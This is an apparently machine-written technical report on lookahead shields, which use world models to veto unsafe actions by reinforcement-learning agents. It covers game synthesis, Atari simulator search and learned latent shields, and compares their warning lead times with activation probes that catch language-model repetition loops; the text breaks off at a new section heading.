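# Lookahead shields: vetoing an agent's unsafe actions with a world model, and how early they warn compared with activation probes

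## What a lookahead shield is and what counts as an early warning

A lookahead shield is a safety component between an automated agent and its environment. The agent may be a walking robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates software. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the shield uses a predictive model to simulate what would follow. If the simulated future breaks a safety constraint, the shield blocks or replaces the action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to learning agents from earlier work on reactive systems, which must respond correctly to every input. Control engineers call a similar component a safety filter. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a neural network's internal state while it computes, can also warn of a failure before it happens, and they need no simulation.

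A simple hopping robot illustrates how a veto works. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) modelled the robot as a weight on a springy leg. Its state at the top of each hop is its normalised height, between 0 and 1, and the only choice is the leg's landing angle, from 0 to 30 degrees. They simulated the combinations of height and angle on a fine grid. From a height of 0.675 or more, there is always a landing angle that keeps the robot hopping. Below 0.675, every angle either causes a fall at once or leads to lower and lower hops until the robot hits the ground.

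Suppose the robot is at 0.75 and its control program proposes an angle that would bring the next hop down to 0.62. The next two hops would look fine, but the model predicts a fall on the third. A shield that simulates three hops rejects the angle and substitutes one that keeps the robot at 0.75. A shield that simulates one hop and checks only for a fall allows the angle, and after that no landing angle can prevent the fall.

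### The reinforcement-learning loop

Much of the work on shields concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the hopping robot, the state is the height, the action is the landing angle, and the reward could be one point per completed hop.

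Nothing in this loop keeps the agent safe while it learns. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to discover their consequences, and that penalizing unsafe actions does not guarantee safety even after training. Engineers therefore add a safety constraint, often a set of states that the agent must never enter, such as those in which a robot has fallen or a car has hit a pedestrian. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a looser constraint in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. They gave failure states a cost and required the expected discounted sum of costs to stay below a limit, which alone would allow an occasional fall. A shield instead constrains individual actions.

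### The four parts of a shield

Every lookahead shield contains a world model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Applying the model repeatedly produces a rollout, which is one simulated future. The number of steps checked is the lookahead horizon. The world model can be the exact rules of a game, equations of motion, or a neural network fitted to past experience. The shield's guarantees hold only relative to this model. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has correctly classified the object ahead.

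The shield also needs a test for whether a predicted state is unsafe. For simulated walking robots, the test can be a line of code. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) counted a violation when the robot fell over or, for a running robot called the half-cheetah, when its head touched the ground. Such tests are harder to write when the model predicts camera images or web pages, because no single number in the prediction indicates whether the state is unsafe.

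The shield uses a decision threshold to determine whether its predictions justify a veto. With a deterministic model, one predicted violation may be enough. With a probabilistic model, Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the agent can still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps at or below ε after taking it. They tested ε = 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind, with *h* = 20. With ε = 0, the drone learned to take a long detour around a building. With the two higher values, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with ε = 0 or no shield, but it committed more violations during training than with ε = 0.

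The words "smallest achievable" assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action in question, so the shield vetoes only what later caution could not repair. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this can let the total risk exceed the limit. If the limit is 10% over four steps and an action has a 10% chance of disaster, the shield permits the action at the first step because the agent could be careful from then on, and it permits the action at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes the action all four times runs a total risk of about 34%. A shield can avoid this optimism by simulating the agent's own policy, but it will then sometimes veto an action whose consequences a better policy could have escaped.

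When the shield rejects an action, a backup policy takes over. This policy may simply brake or land, or it may be a separately designed controller. Yang and colleagues gave a four-legged robot a recovery policy that took control whenever the robot entered a "safety trigger set" of near-fall states from which the policy could still save it. Unlike the world model in the hopping example, theirs was used to decide when to hand control back. It simulated the learning policy's next steps, and the system returned control to that policy only if the simulated path stayed clear of the trigger set. The initial takeover depended only on the current state, which shows that a system can have both a world model and a backup policy without forecasting before it intervenes.

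*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter slightly differently, into a fallback policy, an intervention scheme and a monitor, which here consists of the world model, the test and the threshold. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes rollout-based monitors from value-based ones, which simulate nothing and instead compute a single number for the present state, sometimes together with the proposed action, to represent the whole future. A safety critic is a value-based monitor that has learned this number from data. It is faster than a rollout, but it produces no simulated fall for an engineer to inspect.

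### Why a warning can come too late

The violation is the moment at which the constraint breaks. An alarm before that moment is not necessarily early, because the violation may already be unavoidable. At a height of 0.62, for example, the hopping robot has not violated any constraint, but it is certain to fall. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable (this report uses "unrecoverable") if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop, even with immediate braking. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could register a fall.

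Other fields define the same boundary by describing the safe states. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) uses a definition from research on legged robots, in which a state is viable if at least one path from it never reaches a fall. The paper notes that few tools exist for computing viability, even when the set of fallen states is known exactly. Control theorists use the term "maximal safe set", and Wang and colleagues explain that no control signal can prevent failure from a state outside this set. Engineers can usually specify what counts as a violation, but to find the unrecoverable states they also need to know how the system moves, and a world model is one source of that knowledge.

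Thomas and colleagues assume that once the system enters an unrecoverable state, a violation follows within some fixed number of steps, *H*\*, whatever actions the agent takes. A perfect model that simulates the proposed action, and then every sequence of *H*\* more actions, will therefore show whether the action leads to such a state. A shorter lookahead may miss the violation. For a car, *H*\* is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

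The assumption seems reasonable for cars but less so for the hopping robot. If the robot starts barely below 0.675, it may lose so little height per hop that it falls only many hops later. A longer horizon could help, but the model's errors compound because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Thomas and colleagues used simulated futures of 10 steps to penalise unsafe behaviour during training. Their system does not veto actions when the agent is about to take them.

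Research on automated driving directly measures the deadline for avoiding a collision. Time to collision is the time left until impact if nothing changes. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) also describes the time to react, the latest moment at which a manoeuvre from a chosen list, such as braking or steering, can still avoid the collision. *The Safety Shell* (2023) uses a similar quantity, the last safe intervention time, and sets it to zero when no available response would remove the predicted risk. An alarm two seconds before impact is too late to avoid the collision if the last effective manoeuvre had to begin three seconds before impact.

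The deadline also depends on how good the backup policy is, since a state may be recoverable through actions that the backup would never choose. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) measured this indirectly on the two-legged robot Digit. They trained a neural network to predict falls from short windows of the robot's recent motion. In 200 simulated pushing tests, the network raised no false alarms, and its alarms came 1.17 seconds before the fall on average, compared with a minimum of 0.2 seconds that the researchers had set in advance. Switching to a recovery controller at the alarm prevented 97% of the falls that would otherwise have happened. This is better evidence that the alarms were useful than the average lead time, because it shows that nearly all of them came while the controller could still prevent the fall. The tests were easy, though, because every push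 landed on the centre of the robot's back, as in the training data.

### What an activation probe reads

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of a neural network layer, which are the list of numbers the layer produces. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because a probe has its own trainable weights and leaves the network unchanged. To train a linear probe, researchers run the network on examples with known outcomes, record the activations, and fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum separates failures from successes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, did this for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their probe computes the score *s*ₜ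 = σ(*w* · LN(*h*ₜ) + *b*), where *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, LN rescales it, *w* and *b* are the fitted weights and offset, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. They studied repetition, a failure in which a response enters a loop and never leaves it. In training, they labelled tokens as positive from 256 tokens before the loop onward, so that the probe would learn to give a high score before the loop was visible in the text. The score for a token is available as soon as the network has computed the chosen layer for that token, before the rest of the response is generated.

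### Lead to action and lead to harm

An alarm's lead to action is the time from the alarm to the execution of the action it concerns. Its lead to harm is the time from the alarm to the violation, and is positive when the alarm comes first. An alarm is useful only if the backup policy can take effect before the system leaves its last recoverable state.

For the hopping robot, the shield's alarm comes at the top of the hop, after the control program has proposed the bad angle and before the leg lands at it. The lead to action is a fraction of one hop, and the lead to harm is three hops. The robot is then in its last recoverable state, so the veto is just in time. A simpler monitor that doesn't check proposed actions and sounds when the height drops below 0.675 still has a lead to harm of two hops, but its alarm comes after the fatal action, too late to prevent the fall.

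For a language model, the counterpart of the violation is the onset, the first token of the failure. De Negri and colleagues count an alarm as an early warning only if it precedes the onset, and as a detection otherwise. They subtract in the other direction, so their warnings have negative leads. Unlike a fall, text generation can be stopped at any token, so even a short positive lead can prevent the failure from appearing, as long as nobody has acted on the output. Stopping is less reliable when the model operates software, because a command that deletes files may be impossible to undo, and the alarm then has to come before the command runs.

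Lead times also mean little without a count of false alarms, since a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every task has the longest possible lead. De Negri and colleagues therefore limit in advance the share of healthy responses in which a monitor may raise an alarm, a limit called the false-alarm budget. They set the alarm threshold to meet that budget on one set of responses and measure the timing on another.

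The case for lookahead is that a model can anticipate violations "before they occur", as Thomas and colleagues put it, whereas a probe's score appears only as the computation unfolds. Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to different intervals. A shield that checks proposals has to wait until the agent has finished computing one, while a probe can read the network partway through that computation and may therefore have the longer lead to action. The shield's advantage, if it has one, should be in lead to harm, which is limited by its horizon; the accuracy of its model determines how much of that horizon is usable. A probe has no explicit horizon, so how far ahead its signal reaches has to be measured. De Negri and colleagues found alarms before most onsets in two of three language models. The question to test is whether a shield leaves more time before the last recoverable state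 than a probe does at the same false-alarm budget.

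## Shields with an exact model: synthesis and simulator search

Lookahead works best with an exact model, because the shield's predictions cannot be wrong. An engineer can analyse the whole model in advance and store the safe actions for every state, or the shield can run the model forward a few steps whenever the agent proposes an action. Alshiekh and colleagues used the first method, called synthesis. It catches violations any number of steps ahead, but only if the model is small enough to analyse completely.

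### From a specification to a game

Synthesis starts from an exact statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Their shields enforce safety properties, which a finite stretch of behaviour can permanently violate. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because a late drone might still arrive.

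Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent controls the valve and has to learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The specification requires that the tank never overflows or runs dry and that the valve never switches too soon. The rule for closing the valve reads:

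G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. For the tank, this consists of the flow ranges above. It contains no probabilities, and it leaves out energy use, which doesn't affect safety. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real tank can do, though it may also allow things the real tank never does.

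The specification and the abstraction define a safety game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the game reaches a state that breaks the specification. The game treats the water supply as an opponent only to cover every possible flow. The tank's game has 602 states.

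The algorithm that Könighofer and colleagues describe solves the game backwards. It starts with the set of states that already violate the specification, then adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a move that leads into the set. It repeats this step until the set stops growing, and the running time is proportional to the size of the game. Könighofer and colleagues call the added states dangerous. These states are unrecoverable if the environment always makes the worst move for the agent. The remaining states form the winning region, and an action is safe if it keeps the system in that region whatever the environment does next.

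For the upper limit of the tank, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. Suppose the valve has to stay open for one more second and the level is 98 litres or more. The inflow could add 2 litres, so the tank could reach 100. These states are dangerous.
2. With two compulsory seconds left, the same reasoning makes every level from 96 litres upward dangerous.
3. Opening the valve at 94 litres could raise the level to 96 with two compulsory seconds left, so the shield must forbid it. At 93 litres the worst case is 99, which is allowed.

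Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. From 4 litres, three seconds of maximum outflow would leave 1 litre.

This procedure amounts to unlimited lookahead. Each pass extends the analysis by one step, and the algorithm stops only when another pass would add nothing, so it covers violations any number of steps ahead. While the agent is running, the shield looks up the current state in the solved game rather than simulating the future. It needs to check only one step because the winning region already accounts for everything that could follow.

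The veto at 94 litres comes three seconds before the earliest possible overflow. A later veto would not help, because the valve cannot close again within those three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk that no later actions could remove.

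A shield can meet this standard and still raise many false alarms. Suppose the inflow is usually 1.5 litres per second and the outflow 0.5. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then bring the level to only 97 litres after three seconds, but the shield blocks it anyway. The proof of minimal interference shows only that a blocked action could lead to a violation, while a false-alarm budget depends on how often such actions would.

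### Before or after the agent

Once the game is solved, the shield can go before or after the agent. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the actions the agent proposes, as the shields described so far do.

The pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to set up. It also rules out unsafe actions before the agent computes anything, because it doesn't wait for the agent to propose one. The set of actions must be small enough to list.

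A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer must decide how to update it when the shield replaces its proposed action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for the unsafe proposal or crediting the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second rule, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions either, so the shield has to stay in place after training under both rules.

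They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for corrections found the best path, while the others took longer ones. The choice of replacement therefore affects the agent's performance even when every replacement is safe.

In the remaining experiments, the shields kept the agents safe with little or no loss of reward. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's score stayed about the same. Where the paper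 reports synthesis times, each shield took two seconds or less. But the abstractions were tiny. The one for the car recorded only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only the environments that the abstraction describes. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", in which the system has won and every action is allowed. For example, the shield permits opening the tank's valve at 93 litres. If a pressure surge pushed 3 litres per second through the valve, opening it then could add 9 litres and flood the tank, even though the shield had worked as designed.

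Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM* that the same dependence on the model limits every shield. One remedy is to assume the worst case, as in their demonstration of a delivery drone that shares its airspace with a second drone, which they model as trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided during training, and this result holds however the second drone behaves, as long as the model allows its movements.

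The basic construction assumes that the shield always knows the current state, but real sensors report late, which can cause errors. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extended synthesis to delayed observations. The Seaquest experiment avoided the problem. Although the agent saw only the screen, the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the emulator, the program that imitates the game console.

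The other limit is the size of the model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but only after someone has written the model down. Many systems have no written model, even when a perfect simulator exists.

### Searching the simulator

Atari 2600 games are systems of this kind. The emulator reproduces every game exactly, but the rules are written in machine code, and nobody has a compact description from which to build a safety game. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the emulator itself as the world model. Its shield runs the game forward from the current state, checks what happens, and rolls it back.

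They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some concern the number of lives left and others the score. The rest require a program that inspects the screen, for example to check whether the gun in Assault has overheated. They then tested seven trained agents from 30 slightly different starting positions per game. The agent respected the property in all 30 runs for only 72 of the 301 agent-property pairs, and every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties.

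Their bounded-prescience shield takes a trained agent and changes only its choice of actions. It uses a horizon of *H* steps and works as follows:

1. The shield assumes that the agent's preferred action is fine and simulates the agent's own play for *H* steps.
2. If this path contains no violation, the shield allows the action.
3. If it does, the shield rolls the game back and searches the other sequences of actions. It picks the action that the agent ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe path of *H* steps.
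4. If no safe path exists, the shield lets the agent do what it originally intended.

A policy that follows this rule has what the paper calls bounded safety. In every state, it picks an action that begins a safe path of *H* steps if there is one. One safe path is enough because the game is deterministic, so the agent can follow the path it has found. The tests varied only the starting position, which kept play deterministic. Atari researchers often add randomness during play too, for example by making the emulator repeat the previous action 25% of the time. One safe path would then not be enough, since the agent might be unable to follow it.

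Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield with *H* = 5 on two agents, DQN and IQN, again with 30 runs for each game and property. With no further training, both agents satisfied all of what they call shallow properties in every run. A property is shallow if, for every violation, a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames earlier. One example is never overheating the gun in Assault, because the agent can prevent overheating by not firing just beforehand.

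The shield could not prevent violations of most of the other properties. The DQN agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent violated 21. The results show that a short search reliably prevents mistakes that the agent could have avoided by acting differently a moment earlier. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that the shield improves the safety of all agents across all games.

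A longer horizon would catch more violations, but the computation needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially. With *n* actions available at each step, there are up to *n*^*H* paths. The Atari console has 18 possible actions, which gives about 1.9 million paths for *H* = 5 and 3.6 trillion for *H* = 10. The shield usually avoids searching this many, because the agent's own path is safe in most states and the search ends there. It also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next. But it has to rule out every path to establish that no safe one exists, so the search takes longest when a violation can no longer be avoided. Later systems sample a limited number of rollouts instead of enumerating every path.

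The shield fails most clearly on Bowling:no-hit, a property that requires the player never to miss all the pins. The ball misses hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. A shield that looks five steps ahead does not detect a bad throw when it is made, because the ball is still rolling when the simulation ends. It detects the miss only when the ball is almost at the pins and no action can help. It then finds no safe path and hands control back to the agent. Extending the horizon to 200 steps would make the worst-case number of paths more than 250 digits long.

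The policy satisfies bounded safety throughout this episode, because the definition imposes no requirement when no safe path exists. Even with a perfect model, a bounded shield can therefore let the agent enter an unrecoverable state if the violation lies beyond its horizon. Its alarm then comes up to *H* steps before the harm, but after the last recoverable state. To prevent this, the horizon has to cover the whole unrecoverable stretch before the violation, which lasts a few frames for an overheating gun and hundreds of frames for a bowling ball.

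### Separating safety from the horizon

A short search is safe if it can end in states already proved harmless. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) assumes that an engineer has supplied a safety controller and a set of states in which it can keep the system forever. Control engineers call this a terminal safe set when they require a finite prediction to end in it. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the set, so one step of lookahead is enough for a hard guarantee, as it is with the winning region of a solved game.

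The longer prediction instead helps the shield choose a good replacement action. Many shields respond to an unsafe action with a fixed fallback such as stopping. Jin and colleagues' shield checks whether the agent's plan stays safe for the next *N* steps. If it doesn't, the shield makes a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of each action's future reward. It updates this copy by simulating nearby moves, with unsafe moves already corrected, and then uses the updated estimates to pick an action. The method builds on Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns from both real and simulated experience.

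They trained an agent on a small grid and then placed new obstacles across its usual path. The agent ran into them when it had no shield, and stood in front of them indefinitely when the shield only stopped it. With *N* = 0 it was still looping after 30 steps, but with *N* = 1 it reached the goal. Averaged over several starting positions, its paths were about 6% longer than optimal with *N* = 1 and 5% longer with *N* = 2. Computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

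All the shielded agents avoided collisions, so the longer horizon improved only their performance, and not in every grid. In a second grid, where a closed gate opened at the third time step, the shield that simply stopped the agent did best because waiting happened to be the right decision.

The guarantee is only as good as the supplied controller, whose design Jin and colleagues leave to others. They also point out that worst-case prediction quickly becomes restrictive when obstacles move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid.

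### When the probabilities come from data

Engineers often know which states are dangerous and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is. They can estimate the probabilities from data and treat the estimates as exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach in three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. With small and moderate amounts of data, shields built on these estimates frequently missed the required level of safety, although the agents often earned high rewards.

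The alternative is to give each probability a range and plan for the worst value in it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot experiment. They estimate each transition probability and then add a margin on either side:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*N* )

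Here *N* is the number of times the action was recorded in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the range. For 90% confidence that every range contains its true probability, the method divides the remaining 10% among all the transitions in the model.

Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the data suggest that an action leads to a crash 5% of the time. If the data include 100 uses of the action, the margin is about 22 percentage points, so the shield has to allow for a crash probability of 27%. With 10,000 uses, the margin is about 2 points and the worst case is 7%. A shield with a 20% limit would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second, although the estimate is the same, so scarce data lead to false alarms rather than missed violations.

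The shield of Galesloot and colleagues computes, for every state and action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It removes every action whose probability is below a set limit. They prove that, at the chosen confidence level, all remaining actions also meet this limit in the real environment. The proof assumes that the engineers know the unsafe states and the possible transitions, and that every state has at least one acceptable action. If a state has none, the shield allows the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies.

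They tested the method on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Shielded agents generally did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, and the difference was largest in Pacman, where the model had about 118,000 states. There, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The evidence for safety is less direct, because the paper infers it from the rewards, which are negative only in unsafe states. A negative average proves that the agent sometimes entered unsafe states, but it could also have entered them when the average was positive.

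This shield also ignores risks the agent has already taken, so, as in the earlier example, it can permit an action with a 10% chance of disaster four times in a row. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues correct this by adding a risk budget that tracks the risk already taken. If the total limit is 10%, the first such action uses up the whole budget, and if the agent survives, it has to choose risk-free actions from then on. They prove that every policy that obeys the shield keeps its total risk within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges.

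In the experiments, these shields met the required level of safety at every sample size where they could be built, although each measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Agents earned less reward when data were scarce, but with more data they performed nearly as well as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the required level of safety. The largest samples contained 20,000 observations of every action in every state. Collecting them requires a complete list of states, which is available for a Pacman maze but not for a robot's camera images.

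## Latent shielding: checking actions in a learned world model

A shield that has no written model or exact simulator needs a world model learned from experience. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) built such a shield in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* and called the method latent shielding. The only safety input it needs from the engineer is a signal at each time step that indicates whether a violation has occurred. The system uses these signals and a record of past observations and actions to learn how the environment changes and which states are violations. The shield then simulates each proposed action in the learned model.

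### The recurrent state-space model

A 64 by 64 pixel image in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, and predicting all of them at every step of every rollout would be slow. A latent model compresses the agent's observations into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts only how that list changes. He and colleagues used the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. It is also the world model in Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning agent that trains its policy on simulated experience.

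The latent state has two parts. The deterministic part, *h*, follows exactly from earlier latent states and actions and serves as a memory. The stochastic part, *z*, is a random sample, which lets the model represent events that it cannot predict with certainty. In He and colleagues' grid world, *h* had 200 numbers and *z* had 30. While the agent interacts with the real environment, each time step involves three calculations:

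1. A recurrent network computes the new memory, *h*ₜ = f(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), from the previous latent state and action.
2. An encoder combines *h*ₜ with the new image and outputs a probability distribution, from which the model samples *z*ₜ.
3. A transition predictor outputs its own distribution for *z*ₜ from *h*ₜ alone, without the image.

Training reduces the difference between the two distributions, so the transition predictor learns to predict the encoder's output before the image arrives. The model can then produce a rollout in latent space without images by sampling *z* from the transition predictor, feeding the sample into the next step and repeating. But standard training compares the distributions only one step ahead, and Hafner and colleagues point out that the best one-step model is not always the best at predicting many steps.

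They also tested whether the model needs both its deterministic and stochastic parts, using six simulated control tasks. A purely deterministic model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions, while a purely stochastic one has trouble retaining information over several steps, such as where a cart was before it left the camera's view. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. The stochastic part is also useful to a shield because repeated rollouts from the same state can end differently, and the share that ends badly estimates the risk.

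Additional networks, called heads, read the latent state. One reconstructs the image and another predicts the reward. He and colleagues added a third, a violation classifier that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. It learns from the recorded violation signals, with violations weighted three times as heavily as safe steps. All the parts train together, so the classifier's errors also affect what the latent state keeps.

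### From a latent state to a veto

When the agent proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. It simulates the proposed action from the current latent state and then lets the agent's own policy choose the remaining actions, up to a horizon of *H* steps. It can add a little random noise to these later actions to cover a wider range of behaviour.
2. It counts the rollout as unsafe if the classifier labels any state in it unsafe.
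3. It repeats this *N* times and vetoes the action if the unsafe share exceeds a threshold ε.
4. After a veto, it tries the other actions until it finds one that passes. If none does, the agent takes a random action.

The settings listed for the grid world are *N* = 20 and ε = 0.15, so the shield vetoes an action only when at least four of the 20 rollouts are unsafe. With so few samples, the shield would make errors even with a perfect model. It would pass an action with a 30% chance of leading to a violation about 11% of the time, and veto an action with a 10% chance about 13% of the time.

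He and colleagues sample only what the agent is likely to do, which takes less computation than the bounded-prescience shield's exhaustive search. If no action passes, the state may be unrecoverable or the model may be wrong, and their last resort, a random action, is a poor response to either.

An action that passes the check is only probably safe in the learned model. He and colleagues acknowledge that their shield has no formal guarantee in the real environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of shields that rely on learned latent representations, which usually have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. In the more recent *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove safety for environments small enough to list every state, but their version for Dreamer keeps the guarantee only if the learned model is accurate enough.

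### Results in a grid world and on a cliff road

He and colleagues tested the shield in two simulated environments. In Visual Grid World, the agent sees an image of a grid and moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. It earns 100 points for reaching a target and loses 40 for entering a red square, which counts as a violation. Episodes last 500 steps, and the grid is either fixed or procedurally generated. The shield's horizon was two steps.

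In Cliff Driver, a car has 20 steps to get as close as possible to the edge of a cliff without going over. The agent observes the car's speed and distance to the edge and controls its acceleration. At each step, the controls may stick, making the car repeat the previous action. He et al. set the probability of sticking to 10% or 50% and used a horizon of six steps.

The experiments compared the latent shield with Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with a bounded-prescience shield that had access to the exact simulator, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO learns without a world model and limits the expected number of violations rather than vetoing actions. The results are averages over five agents of each type, trained from different random seeds.

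| Environment | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Exact simulator | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Violations per test episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| | Violations in training | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| | Reward per test episode | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 | −2,925 |
| Generated grids | Violations per test episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
| | Violations in training | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |
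| | Reward per test episode | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 | −1,588 |
| Cliff, 10% sticking | Violations per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| | Violations in training | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
| | Reward per test episode | 8.57 | 10.76 | 10.50 | 7.56 |
| Cliff, 50% sticking | Violations per test episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| | Violations in training | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |
| | Reward per test episode | 8.10 | 6.63 | 7.10 | 6.44 |

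The latent shield helped most clearly in the grid world at test time, where it cut violations to less than a seventh of the unshielded number and the agent earned more reward. Protection was weaker during training. Violations fell by 45% in the fixed grid but by only 8% in the generated grids, which is less than the variation between agents of the same type.

He and colleagues trained the CPO agents for longer than the latent-shielded agents, twice as long in the grid world and five times as long on the cliff road, so violations are better compared per training step. By that measure, CPO still committed several times as many violations as the latent-shielded agent in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the generated grids, it committed fewer but earned a negative reward.

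The cliff results are less conclusive. With 10% sticking, neither the shielded nor the unshielded Dreamer agent went over the cliff in testing, and the shielded one earned less. Unnecessary vetoes could explain the difference, but the rewards varied too much to tell. With 50% sticking, the latent shield did about as well as the shield that used the exact simulator (0.18 and 0.22 violations per episode, with standard deviations of about 1). The simulator's shield fails here because sticking controls can take the car off its safe path. If the driver brakes just after accelerating, there is a 12.5% chance that the car will fail to brake for three steps in a row. He and colleagues suggest that the latent model handles this randomness better. The latent shield also needed no more than 20 rollouts per decision, while the simulator's shield checked 1,024 paths.

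These experiments are a weak test of early warning. In the grid world, an agent on a safe square can always stay still, so no safe state is unrecoverable and a veto one step before the violation is early enough. The cliff road is a better test because a car needs time to stop, but the shield can look at most six steps ahead. A much longer horizon is sometimes necessary. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the final policy took the dangerous road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a 100-step horizon, it took the safe road and had no violations.

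He and colleagues also do not report how many vetoes were false alarms, and their results do not isolate the effect of the vetoes. During training, the agent received a penalty instead of its normal reward whenever the shield intervened, which taught it to propose fewer unsafe actions. Some of the improvement at test time may therefore come from a more cautious policy.

### Learning from violations

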